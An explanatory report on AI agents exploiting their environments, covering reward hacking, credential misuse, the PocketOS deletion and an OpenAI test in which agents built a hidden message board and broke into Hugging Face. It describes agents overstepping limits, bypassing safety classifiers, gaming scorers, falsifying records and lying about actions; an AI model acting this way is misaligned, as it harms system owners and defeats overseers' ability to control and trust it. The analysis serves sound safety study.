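# AI agents that find hacks and vulnerabilities in their environments, and the guardrails developers add in response

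## What does it mean for an AI agent to find a hack in its environment?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or company software. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers a question, an agent reads files, runs programs, takes in the results and tries another way if the first one fails. Its environment is everything it can act on during the task: files, tools, networks, accounts, other agents and any program that scores its work. Agents sometimes complete a task in a way that nobody intended, which people who build these systems call a hack. Hacks range from copying an answer that someone left in a folder to breaking into another company's servers.

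Suppose a manager asks an agent to fill in a quarterly sales report. The figures are in a spreadsheet on the company's shared drive, but the agent cannot open it because its credential (a password, token or key that gives access to a system) does not cover that folder. The restriction may be deliberate. Under the security rule of least privilege, a user or program gets only the access its task needs, and somebody may have misjudged what this task needed. The company may also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The folder's permissions and the sandbox are both guardrails, which are measures that prevent, block, flag or discourage unwanted actions by an agent. Guardrails can be in software, in permissions or in the model's own training.

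An agent that cannot open a file could tell the manager so, or it could keep looking for the numbers. Something close to this happened during a training run at OpenAI on 8 May 2026, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive but had no internet access to fetch them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agent reasoned at length and then tried, but failed, to break through an internal service that supplied software packages, one of the few tools it could reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, which is one with no permitted solution. Such tasks are usually set by mistake.

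### A shortcut, a misconfiguration or a vulnerability

Suppose the agent with the sales report keeps looking and finds a finished draft of the same report in a folder it is allowed to read. It might copy the totals. This is a shortcut, meaning an unintended way to complete a task without exploiting a security flaw. The company may not mind, but a manager who wanted the numbers compiled afresh won't know that the agent copied them.

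The agent might instead discover that the administrator locked the folder but forgot to lock its nightly backup, which every account in the company can open. The software works as designed, but a person has set it up wrongly. This is a *misconfiguration*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that "may lead to vulnerabilities". A password in a file that everyone can read is also a misconfiguration.

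The drive's own software might instead contain a programming error that gives the spreadsheet to someone with no right to it. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they are not permitted to do, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. The open backup would also count as a vulnerability under this definition, but official definitions disagree about such cases. Among those NIST lists, one covers only mistakes in computer software, while another includes procedures, design and internal controls. In practice, the cases differ in who can fix them. Whoever set the task can delete the old draft, and the company's administrator can close the backup, but only the maker can correct the program, and every other customer stays exposed until the correction arrives.

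Finding any of these weaknesses does no harm in itself. An agent that notices the open backup and tells the manager about it has helped the company. An agent overreaches when it knowingly goes beyond what its task or its user allowed, whatever type of weakness it uses. Reading the backup after the drive has denied access to the original could be overreach even if the software has no error. A security tester's agent that uses a zero-day against a system its owner has offered for testing has stayed within its task.

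### How reinforcement learning rewards outcomes

Many hacks are found while developers train a model by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. The model attempts a task many times. A program, a person or another model gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the kinds of action that led to high rewards more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns a positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Nobody shows the robot how to move. The method is attractive because it can find solutions its designers did not know, but it can also find solutions they would have ruled out had they thought of them.

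For programming, mathematics and much office work, the reward often depends only on the end result, such as whether the tests pass or the totals match. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, observe that such a check gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the sales report, with a checker that awards 1 for correct totals and 0 for anything else. In 100 attempts, the agent reports the missing file 95 times and copies the old draft 5 times. The honest attempts score 0 and the copies score 1, so training makes copying more common in the next round.

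Wang and colleagues express the problem as a gap, Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is what the developer wants and r̃ is what the checker measures. A copied report has an r̃ of 1 and an r* that may be close to 0. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In their terms, training pushes the model towards outputs that raise r̃ while r* falls.

OpenAI found a real instance when it reviewed old training runs. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a vulnerability in the setup to access the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behavior. OpenAI also points out a difficulty that no checker removes. Developers often want capable agents to find hidden efficiencies, so it is hard to distinguish ingenuity from cheating during training.

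### A flawed score or a loose environment

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, and they sort the reward hacks among them by what was at fault. In some, the scoring was flawed, so the agent scored well without doing what its makers intended. In others, the scoring was reasonable but the environment was insufficiently constrained, and a glitch or omission let the agent bypass the challenge.

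Experiments with the video game StarCraft II provide an example of each. In one, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields, which grow back. The agents exploited this flaw in the reward by holding off from finishing an enemy, waiting for its shield to recover and hitting it again. In another experiment, the reward went up as the researchers had hoped, but the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator gave them control. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. Winning was the right goal, but the environment had a flaw that let the agents leave that area.

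The two categories overlap because the score and the constraints together define the task, so a hack's classification can depend on how researchers fix it. The StarCraft researchers stopped the second trick by changing the constraints. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classified it as a flawed score if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for handing over control. In a hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders took a piece of wall and ran away with it across an endless plain. The researchers both fenced the plain and added a penalty for leaving it, so the case fits either category.

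Other classifications conflict for the same reason. Hamin and Edelman, writing in November 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), divide cheating in tests into "solution contamination", where a model finds information that reveals the answer, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. They count switching off a test's checks as grader gaming, while Wang and colleagues class rewriting tests as an attack on the environment. The distinction helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it is a poor guide to how serious a hack was, since that depends on whose systems the agent touched and whether it had permission.

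### History: 2016 to 2024

The standard early example is a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). They had trained an agent on the computer game CoastRunners, in which players gain points by hitting targets along the course, and had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. Google DeepMind (2020) used the episode to explain what can go wrong when designers give points for steps toward a goal. By the division above, this was a flawed score, although Dharna and colleagues remark that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out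 differently or there had been no lagoon.

In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, head of the testing company Horizon3.ai, describes an early case on real equipment. He says that in 2019 a prototype agent on his co-founder's home network used a factory password to get into a sound card's control page, then began scanning systems beyond that network because a firewall was misconfigured. The account is a founder's recollection from seven years later, and his company sells such agents.

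The issue reached language models in 2024, when OpenAI tested its model o1-preview on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the contestant must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden text, the flag. The target ran in a container, a sealed-off package of software, but the container failed to start, so the model had nothing to break into. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), which retells OpenAI's safety analysis, the model scanned the network, found the service that manages the containers and used it to start the challenge. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* attributes the opening to a bug in the test system's configuration. The model therefore exploited a misconfiguration, but the scoring was sound, since the task was to retrieve the flag and the model did. The 2025 paper says the model "had essentially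 escaped its testing environment", but also notes that the test apparently ran on an isolated network, from which the model could not readily reach the outside world.

### What has changed since

The boat agent knew only its game and found the lagoon through long trial and error, while o1-preview worked out its hack within a single test. Such hacks were once a curiosity in one developer's safety analysis, but by 2026 evaluators expected and counted them.

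Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test records and found that successful cheating accounted for 0.1 to 0.3 percent of logs in each category on two public benchmarks, and 4.8 percent on an internal one where models crashed a server when they should have exploited a particular flaw in it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts, successful or not. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, as 14.1 percent. The American and British figures measure different things, so they are not evidence of a rise from one year to the next. Both are lower bounds, since the reviewers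 will have missed some cases.

AISI drew its figures from trajectories, which are the full sequences of an agent's reasoning, actions and results in one run. Each one includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which developers can monitor. AISI calls an action cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. The more important change is in what a successful attempt can reach. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI test left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

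### Attackers, criminals and professional testers

News reports often conflate these events with attacks that a person directs, such as prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads the text follows them. For example, an attacker might add a line to the sales spreadsheet telling the agent to send the figures to a stranger. The attacker is then using the victim's own agent against the victim. An agent that finds the open backup does so without instructions from an attacker.

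Criminals can also use their own agents to attack a target. OpenAI calls attacks by coordinated groups of agents "a credible near-term threat" to businesses, a forecast about what people will do with the technology. Agents that find hacks unasked make the forecast more plausible because they demonstrate the skill, but criminal use and unasked hacking have different causes and remedies.

Finally, security companies build agents solely to find flaws. In March 2026 the start-up CodeWall, which McKinsey had not hired, announced that its agent had broken into Lilli, the consultancy's internal AI platform. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent itself proposed the target, citing McKinsey's public policy for people who report security flaws, and within two hours had read and write access to the platform's live database. It got in through SQL injection, a long-known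 type of flaw that lets an outsider's input run as a database command. The database held 46.5 million chat messages, by CodeWall's count, and the standing instructions that govern Lilli's answers, which an intruder could have rewritten. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the run cost $20 in model usage and that he considered McKinsey's policy to be permission.

CodeWall had tested on 28 February and reported the flaw the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability, says the firm fixed it within hours and reports no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), finds the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope of its impact "not fully evidenced". According to The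 Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, he also doubts that a disclosure policy covers systematically reading a database of real users' records. CodeWall sells automated testing, so it had a strong incentive to make the result sound large. The dispute over permission is about CodeWall's conduct, since the agent looked for a way in because CodeWall had set it to do so.

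Testing agents sometimes go beyond the target they were given, as Horizon3's prototype did. Evan Peña of the security start-up Armadin told Axios that one of its agents tried to break out of the virtual machine hosting a basic capture-the-flag exercise because it reasoned that the flag might be on the underlying system. His team had to add guardrails and rules of engagement.

### Where agents make these discoveries

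The consequences of a hack depend on the setting. In training, a hack that earns a reward changes the model and may recur in later tasks. An evaluation, which measures what a model can do, usually doesn't change the model, but a hack can make it appear to have a skill it lacks. Developers may also remove safeguards for evaluations. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations without the filters that block risky requests in its products, to measure the models' full ability.

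Developers' internal use of agents is a separate setting. Staff give agents real work, such as writing code or running experiments, on the company's own systems, sometimes using models not yet available to the public. This work is not confined to a test environment, so an agent that oversteps can affect live accounts and colleagues' files.

When customers use agents, the agents work in documents and software that belong to organisations other than the developer, with whatever permissions an administrator there has set. Developers generally put more safeguards around these products than around their research runs, but often no program scores the work and no researcher reads the trajectory afterwards. AISI warns that cheating can mislead users where success is hard to verify. Someone reading a sales report with plausible totals has little reason to ask where the totals came from.

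## What have agents exploited in ordinary workplace tools?

Most of the detailed public evidence about agents overstepping at work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. With each major model, it publishes a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved before release. The cards cover real work as well as tests because Anthropic's staff use new models for programming while the models are still being trained. They often do this through Claude Code, a tool that lets a model edit files and run commands on an engineer's computer.

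Late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked staff to report anything surprising and collected hundreds of observations. It later did the same with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it gave to a limited group of outside users. For that model, Anthropic reports "a few dozen significant incidents" inside the company, nearly all with versions before the final one. Usually the agent found a password, used access somebody had already given it, or tried another way in when the first failed. Very little of this involved unknown software flaws.

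### Credentials left within reach

An Anthropic employee asked Opus 4.6 to make a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model was not logged in to GitHub. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a personal access token that someone had misplaced there, and used it to make the request on another person's authority. Anthropic says the model knew the token belonged to a different user, and describes the behaviour as irresponsible. The model might have believed that the user would approve, but it had no reason to think that the token's owner had approved.

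A second case is less clear. Opus 4.6 had a task that required searching Anthropic's internal knowledge base, but it had no tool for doing so. It found a Slack token on the computer where it was running and used it to question a bot that answers queries about the knowledge base, posting in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that computer, and the model may have thought they covered anything it found there. Anthropic still lists the case as irresponsible, presumably because access to a computer does not include permission to write to colleagues in someone else's name.

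Earlier versions of Mythos Preview tried to obtain credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In several cases they succeeded, gaining credentials for messaging services, the company's code repository, and Anthropic's API. Occasionally they kept trying after Claude Code had warned them not to work around the obstacle. Those cases are hard to explain as a misunderstanding about permission.

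Anthropic also used interpretability techniques, which try to identify the concepts active in a model's internal calculations, to look for evidence of what the model recognised. In the unwanted actions they analysed, the researchers regularly found representations of rule violation, security risk and concealment, even where the written chain of thought gave no clear sign of them. This suggests that the model often recognised a transgression, although the same concepts might be active in a model that was only considering whether a rule applied. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model also got past a check or hid what they had done.

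After investigating, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. The motive matters for predicting what the model will do next, but the model still took someone's credentials.

Sometimes an agent finds passwords just by following its instructions. The security company NordLayer uncovered a case in which a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file. The same file held passwords for the company's live systems, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an external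 AI service.

The assistant then encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read when they run), which exposed more passwords. It acknowledged the mistake and recommended replacing the credentials only afterwards. For most of the three weeks it was following careless instructions, and nothing in the account suggests that it knew it was doing anything wrong. However, it decided on its own to fetch all the variables. The passwords went to an AI provider, not onto the open web, so "leaked" may suggest a worse outcome than NordLayer found. TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* describes AI Scout, the product that observed the session, as NordLayer's new tool for monitoring how employees use AI, so NordLayer also has a commercial interest in the story.

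Agents can also leave credentials where others will find them. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder, which developers sometimes publish. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found such files in 103,617 public repositories (published project folders). The files exposed 2,539 secrets in 1,994 of those repositories, or about 2 percent. According to Apiiro, common scanning tools mostly miss passwords typed into ordinary commands because they look for text formatted like a key. Anthropic's team said it was looking into prevention. The problem is more one of product design than of agents overreaching, since the developer had approved the command and the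 tool stored it as designed.

### Permissions wider than the task

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta contributed to a serious security incident. Jyoti Mann first reported it in The Information, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, and Meta confirmed it. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the agent posted a reply on the forum without authorisation. The employee who had asked followed its advice, and for nearly two hours engineers had access to sensitive company and user data that they should not have been able to see. Meta classified the incident as "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale.

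Meta disputes how much of this was the agent's fault. A spokesperson told The Guardian (2026) that "no user data was mishandled" and that a human could also give wrong advice. According to Briefly's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the company also said that the agent made no technical changes itself and that the employee dealing with it knew it was a bot. An employee told The Information that other security issues contributed to the incident's severity, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026).

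These points count against the headlines' description of the agent as "rogue". A person made the change that exposed the data, and a colleague could have given the same bad advice. But the engineer who consulted the agent had no chance to check the answer before it went up, because the agent could post it directly. According to the reports, the agent lacked approval to post, but that doesn't mean anyone had forbidden it. It may have taken a request to analyse a question as a request to answer it. Requiring the engineer's approval before each post would have allowed a check whether the agent had ignored a restriction or misunderstood the request.

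Anthropic had similar trouble with agents that could publish online. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was preparing code for an internal user and posted it on a public GitHub page, which the user had not intended. Anthropic's monitoring also found that both earlier versions and the final model very occasionally tried to show employees confidential information by putting it on web pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic saw no malicious intent in these cases, and the model most likely misjudged who could see the pages. Anthropic has since added filters.

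An agent can also widen permissions itself. While monitoring Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model occasionally used overly broad permissions when narrow ones failed. Mythos Preview sometimes started other agents to help with its work and gave them looser restrictions than the user probably intended.

### A second route to a blocked resource

Companies often block one way into a system and leave another open. An agent that gets blocked has to decide whether the company meant to keep it out entirely or only to stop it using that route. Sometimes the answer is fairly obvious. Opus 4.6 once used a feature of an internal Anthropic tool in a way the tool clearly did not support. To do this, it had to switch on a setting by writing out its name, which included a warning in capital letters that anyone who used it for something else would be fired. Anthropic counts this among the "reckless measures"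 the model took to complete tasks.

Other blocks are harder to interpret because nobody intended them. In a longer case, a user asked Mythos Preview to move code from one place to another. It was working in Claude Code's auto mode, where a safety classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The classifier was out of service, which limited what the model could do, and it could not install something it needed. Over about 70 exchanges, it tried roughly 25 different techniques for running commands without the classifier's approval. It finally tried to save a workaround in the user's personal settings, where it might have carried over into later sessions, but was caught. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's description of the case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model.

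The classifier would probably have approved the installation had it been working, since Anthropic says it normally accepted such routine requests. The agent may therefore have had good reason to think the user wanted the work done. But it had no permission to replace the safety check with its own judgement, and the number of attempts makes an innocent mistake unlikely. It could have told the user that the classifier was down. Instead, it carried out what Anthropic calls an "escalating, self-directed search". Mowshowitz regards this and similar cases as serious failures, though not as signs of an overarching goal.

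Anthropic's wider monitoring of Mythos Preview suggests that the circumstances were typical. The model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or a bug stopped it from finishing. These attempts were often ineffective, and none that the monitoring detected were subtle.

There is better evidence of knowing overreach in a case where the user's instruction was explicit. A user told an earlier version to take only read-only actions, meaning it could look at things but not change them. The model needed information it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub, so it tried to post one under a false description. It would not have needed the false description if it had merely misunderstood "read-only". When the system denied the command, the model claimed the attempt had been an accident. Anthropic classes this as clearly dishonest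 behaviour.

In NordLayer's second case, an employee proposed the workaround. The employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, a documentation platform, but the company's official connection appeared to block them. The employee asked whether creating a new access token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it worked, which made the company's restriction ineffective. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer told TechRadar that agents "simply don't know" a company's rules because nobody has trained them as employees. That may explain why the assistant helped, but not why the employee sought a workaround. TechRadar suggests that the employee may have wanted convenience and had no intention of compromising security. If the assistant made an error, it was failing to ask whether the employee had the authority to bypass the block.

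Instructions don't reliably prevent this behavior. Anthropic tested agents on tasks in graphical interfaces, where the agent clicks and types as a person would, after making the intended solution impossible. Opus 4.6 often got around broken web pages by other means, even though its instructions said to use only the interface. Asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself from invented information and sent it. Earlier models had refrained when the instructions discouraged such workarounds, but Opus 4.6 did not. In programming tasks, Anthropic found that instructions could reduce some of the excess initiative, and it changed Claude Code accordingly. How well an instruction works therefore seems to depend on the setting, so an administrator can't assume that a rule that works in one tool will work in another.

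### Commands that cannot be undone

Agents can also use ordinary tools in ways that destroy work, possibly for good. Opus 4.6 once concluded that a process (a running program) it had launched was broken, and it stopped every process belonging to the current user instead of just that one. In another case, it took what Anthropic calls "aggressive action" in a code repository and destroyed a user's existing changes, a loss Anthropic describes as incidental. The model had permission to run commands in both places, and there is no indication that it was trying to destroy anyone's work. It seems to have acted drastically without checking what else would be affected.

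An earlier version of Mythos Preview made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. A researcher asked it to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results, and it ended all similar evaluations on the server, for every user. These runs were costly, and the model had been specifically warned to be careful about this. It might have misjudged how many jobs its command would stop, but ignoring the warning was at least "reckless", as Anthropic put it.

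The Opus 4.7 card describes a case in which someone was using Mythos Preview to find out why a server had fallen behind. The model tried to overwrite a colleague's shared code, which nobody had asked it to do, and a safety check blocked it three times. On the fourth attempt, the model wrote a command specifically to defeat the check, and the user caught it. Even if the model had at first believed it had permission, the three blocks gave it reason to stop.

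The best-known deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, showed his records on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. A coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also gave full control over the live system. The agent's command deleted the production database in nine seconds. The infrastructure provider, Railway, required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too.

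Crane had given the agent written rules, including a ban on destructive commands that the user had not requested. The agent broke that ban, but it may have been wrong about what it was deleting. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This "confession" spread widely online, but it is weak evidence. ServiceNow points out that a model can produce a fluent explanation of an earlier action that has nothing to do with the cause. The session log is better evidence, and it supports the deletion and the search for a token more firmly than any claim about what the agent believed.

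ServiceNow concludes that the surrounding systems failed and the AI model did not. The company sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is partly persuasive. A token limited to web domains could not have deleted the database, and a separate backup would have saved the data. Railway has since changed the command that allowed the immediate deletion. The weak controls explain why the loss was so large, but they do not excuse the agent for running the command when it could have stopped at the credential problem and asked Crane what to do.

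### How often it happens, and who says so

Anthropic is unusual in giving rates. Its automated monitoring of Mythos Preview found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions (single outputs from the model). The model started helper agents with overly loose permissions in less than 0.01 percent of completions, and shared data without authorisation in less than 0.0002 percent. One task can take many completions, so the share of tasks affected could be higher. If a large company's agents produced a million completions a week, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean 100 attempts a week to get round a restriction.

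Anthropic used a Claude model to monitor about 10 percent of Opus 4.6's actions when staff used it in Claude Code. This monitor found occasional incidents like those staff had reported, and nothing worse. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 about as trustworthy overall as its predecessor. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the later system card, Opus 4.7 took reckless or destructive actions less often than Opus 4.6 but more often than Mythos Preview.

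A model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model up to that point, meaning its behaviour best matched what its developers intended, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest risk of this kind. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Staff trusted the model with harder work and watched it less closely, so its rare failures did more damage. A 24-hour test before staff began using it as an agent missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic found only during monitored use.

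All these rates come from Anthropic, which built the models, ran the monitoring and decided what to publish. They also reflect use by engineers at an AI developer, who may give agents wider access than an accounts department would. Because Anthropic publishes so much, it looks worse than companies that publish little. Its recent system cards are the source of 21 of the 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR warns that companies may have failed to report or catch much more severe incidents.

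There is hardly any data from outside Anthropic for calculating how often agents overstep. The Meta incident became public through a news report, the PocketOS deletion through the company's founder, and the NordLayer cases through a company that sells a monitoring product. None of these accounts shows how many agents did similar work without trouble, or how many overstepped unnoticed. Anthropic's small pilot of Mythos Preview with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, though the partners could report only what they had noticed.

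## How did agents in an OpenAI test break into Hugging Face?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. Unlike the workplace cases, in which one agent usually dealt with one obstacle alone, this attack involved hundreds of agents working together for days, although OpenAI had meant to keep each one isolated. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

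OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, with a chronology that starts in April. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside account of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, so this section relies on OpenAI's account for earlier and later events.

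### The test and its package server

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Each task names a flaw in software on a separate target computer. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden flag, and the instructions rule out any other method. Some tasks are impossible because the named flaw does not allow an attack. About a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's runs.

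OpenAI tested several models, but nearly all the agents in the attack ran on two of them. About 95 percent used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. But an agent may need packages to build an attack. Packages are ready-made software that other programs rely on. OpenAI supplied them through JFrog's package server, Artifactory, which it ran inside its own research network. When an agent requested a package, the server could download it from a public site, store a copy and pass it on. This also made the supply more reliable.

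The server could reach the internet even though the sandboxes could not, so an agent that controlled what the server fetched could use it to get online. Many sandboxes also used the same server with the same credential, and agents in all of them could look through the stored copies.

If an agent in one sandbox requests an unusual package, an agent in another sandbox can see in the store that somebody has fetched it. If the first agent can also create a folder on the server, it can put a question in the folder's name, and the second can reply in the same way. Neither agent has to break out of its sandbox to do this. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, JFrog did not specifically design Artifactory to keep users' activity separate.

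### Notes between agents, April to June

The earliest file OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the server dates from 20 April. The agent with the blocked spreadsheet task left another by accident on 8 May, while trying to get internet access through the server. On 12 May, an agent in a different training run was missing a file from a protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

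The next day, 13 May, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file. OpenAI had given this agent web access. After several ordinary searches failed, it guessed that its task might have come from Hugging Face and looked there, using an access token that someone had already exposed publicly. The same day, other agents found notes on the package server and began to leave their own. OpenAI calls the result a "message board". The agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability to create it, because the shared credential already let them write to the server.

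By 26 May, agents had used information on the board to help find a vulnerability that let them reach the internet through the server. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

On the same date, agents in an unrelated experiment used six exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository on the site, then set up a small relay there for web traffic. OpenAI's agents were therefore using other people's credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode with the July attack.

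The research model was in training while the board and the unauthorised internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents picked up the habit from legitimate training that rewarded them for working together through an official tool.

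### Administrator access and the first clean-up

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown vulnerability in the way the server renewed credentials. The vulnerability let them turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator credential. They created administrator accounts and, over the following week, installed programs that let them run their own commands on the server. They also used the board to pass one another commands, results and credentials.

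A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, when something was scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff who responded traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a base for reaching other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. A hacking test produces suspicious traffic by design, which may have made the alert look less serious. But neither the board nor the attack on the package server was part of the test. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

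The agents' activity continued for another week and overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day and found an account, repositories and programs that nobody had authorised, which meant that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a fresh copy of the server running without the old messages. They had also removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could send. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day.

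None of this dealt with the agents' communication. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered. The staff who answered the alert on 27 June had already identified the board. OpenAI allowed its cybersecurity evaluations to resume on 7 July.

### The board returns

OpenAI restarted ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, many of which had large enough budgets to run for several days. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC) an agent reached a public website. By that afternoon, agents were again leaving one another messages on the server, this time in the names of folders instead of in files.

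An agent started the main message board at about 23:00 by creating a folder whose name was a request for ideas. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of other agents on the server. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

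The agents asked each other questions, offered help and shared files, which they split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Some set up personal mailboxes. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. They also adopted words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from damaging shared tools, but this did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

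An agent with a large budget became an important coordinator. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of the 30 agents the researchers sampled had received work that originated with it. It also had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own tasks. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured those that hesitated. Some volunteers tried to shut down the software they were supposed to attack, hoping an easier version would replace it, but the researchers never saw that replacement happen.

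Wijk and colleagues relied on AI models for most of the analysis because they had far too much text to read themselves. They warn that these models may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The number of messages is therefore more certain than how well the agents worked together.

### What the agents were after

Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and one of them confirmed the method against a real flag. They did not submit the flags because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that a model would read their trajectories and reject any flag obtained without the named vulnerability. OpenAI had not set up such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have gotten a perfect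 score by submitting the flags they generated.

The agents on the board therefore spent most of the next two days looking for ways to deceive a scorer that did not work as they supposed. As part of this effort, agents falsified records of some of their own actions in about 7 percent of the trajectories the researchers examined, though apparently only in small tests. The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scoring worked.

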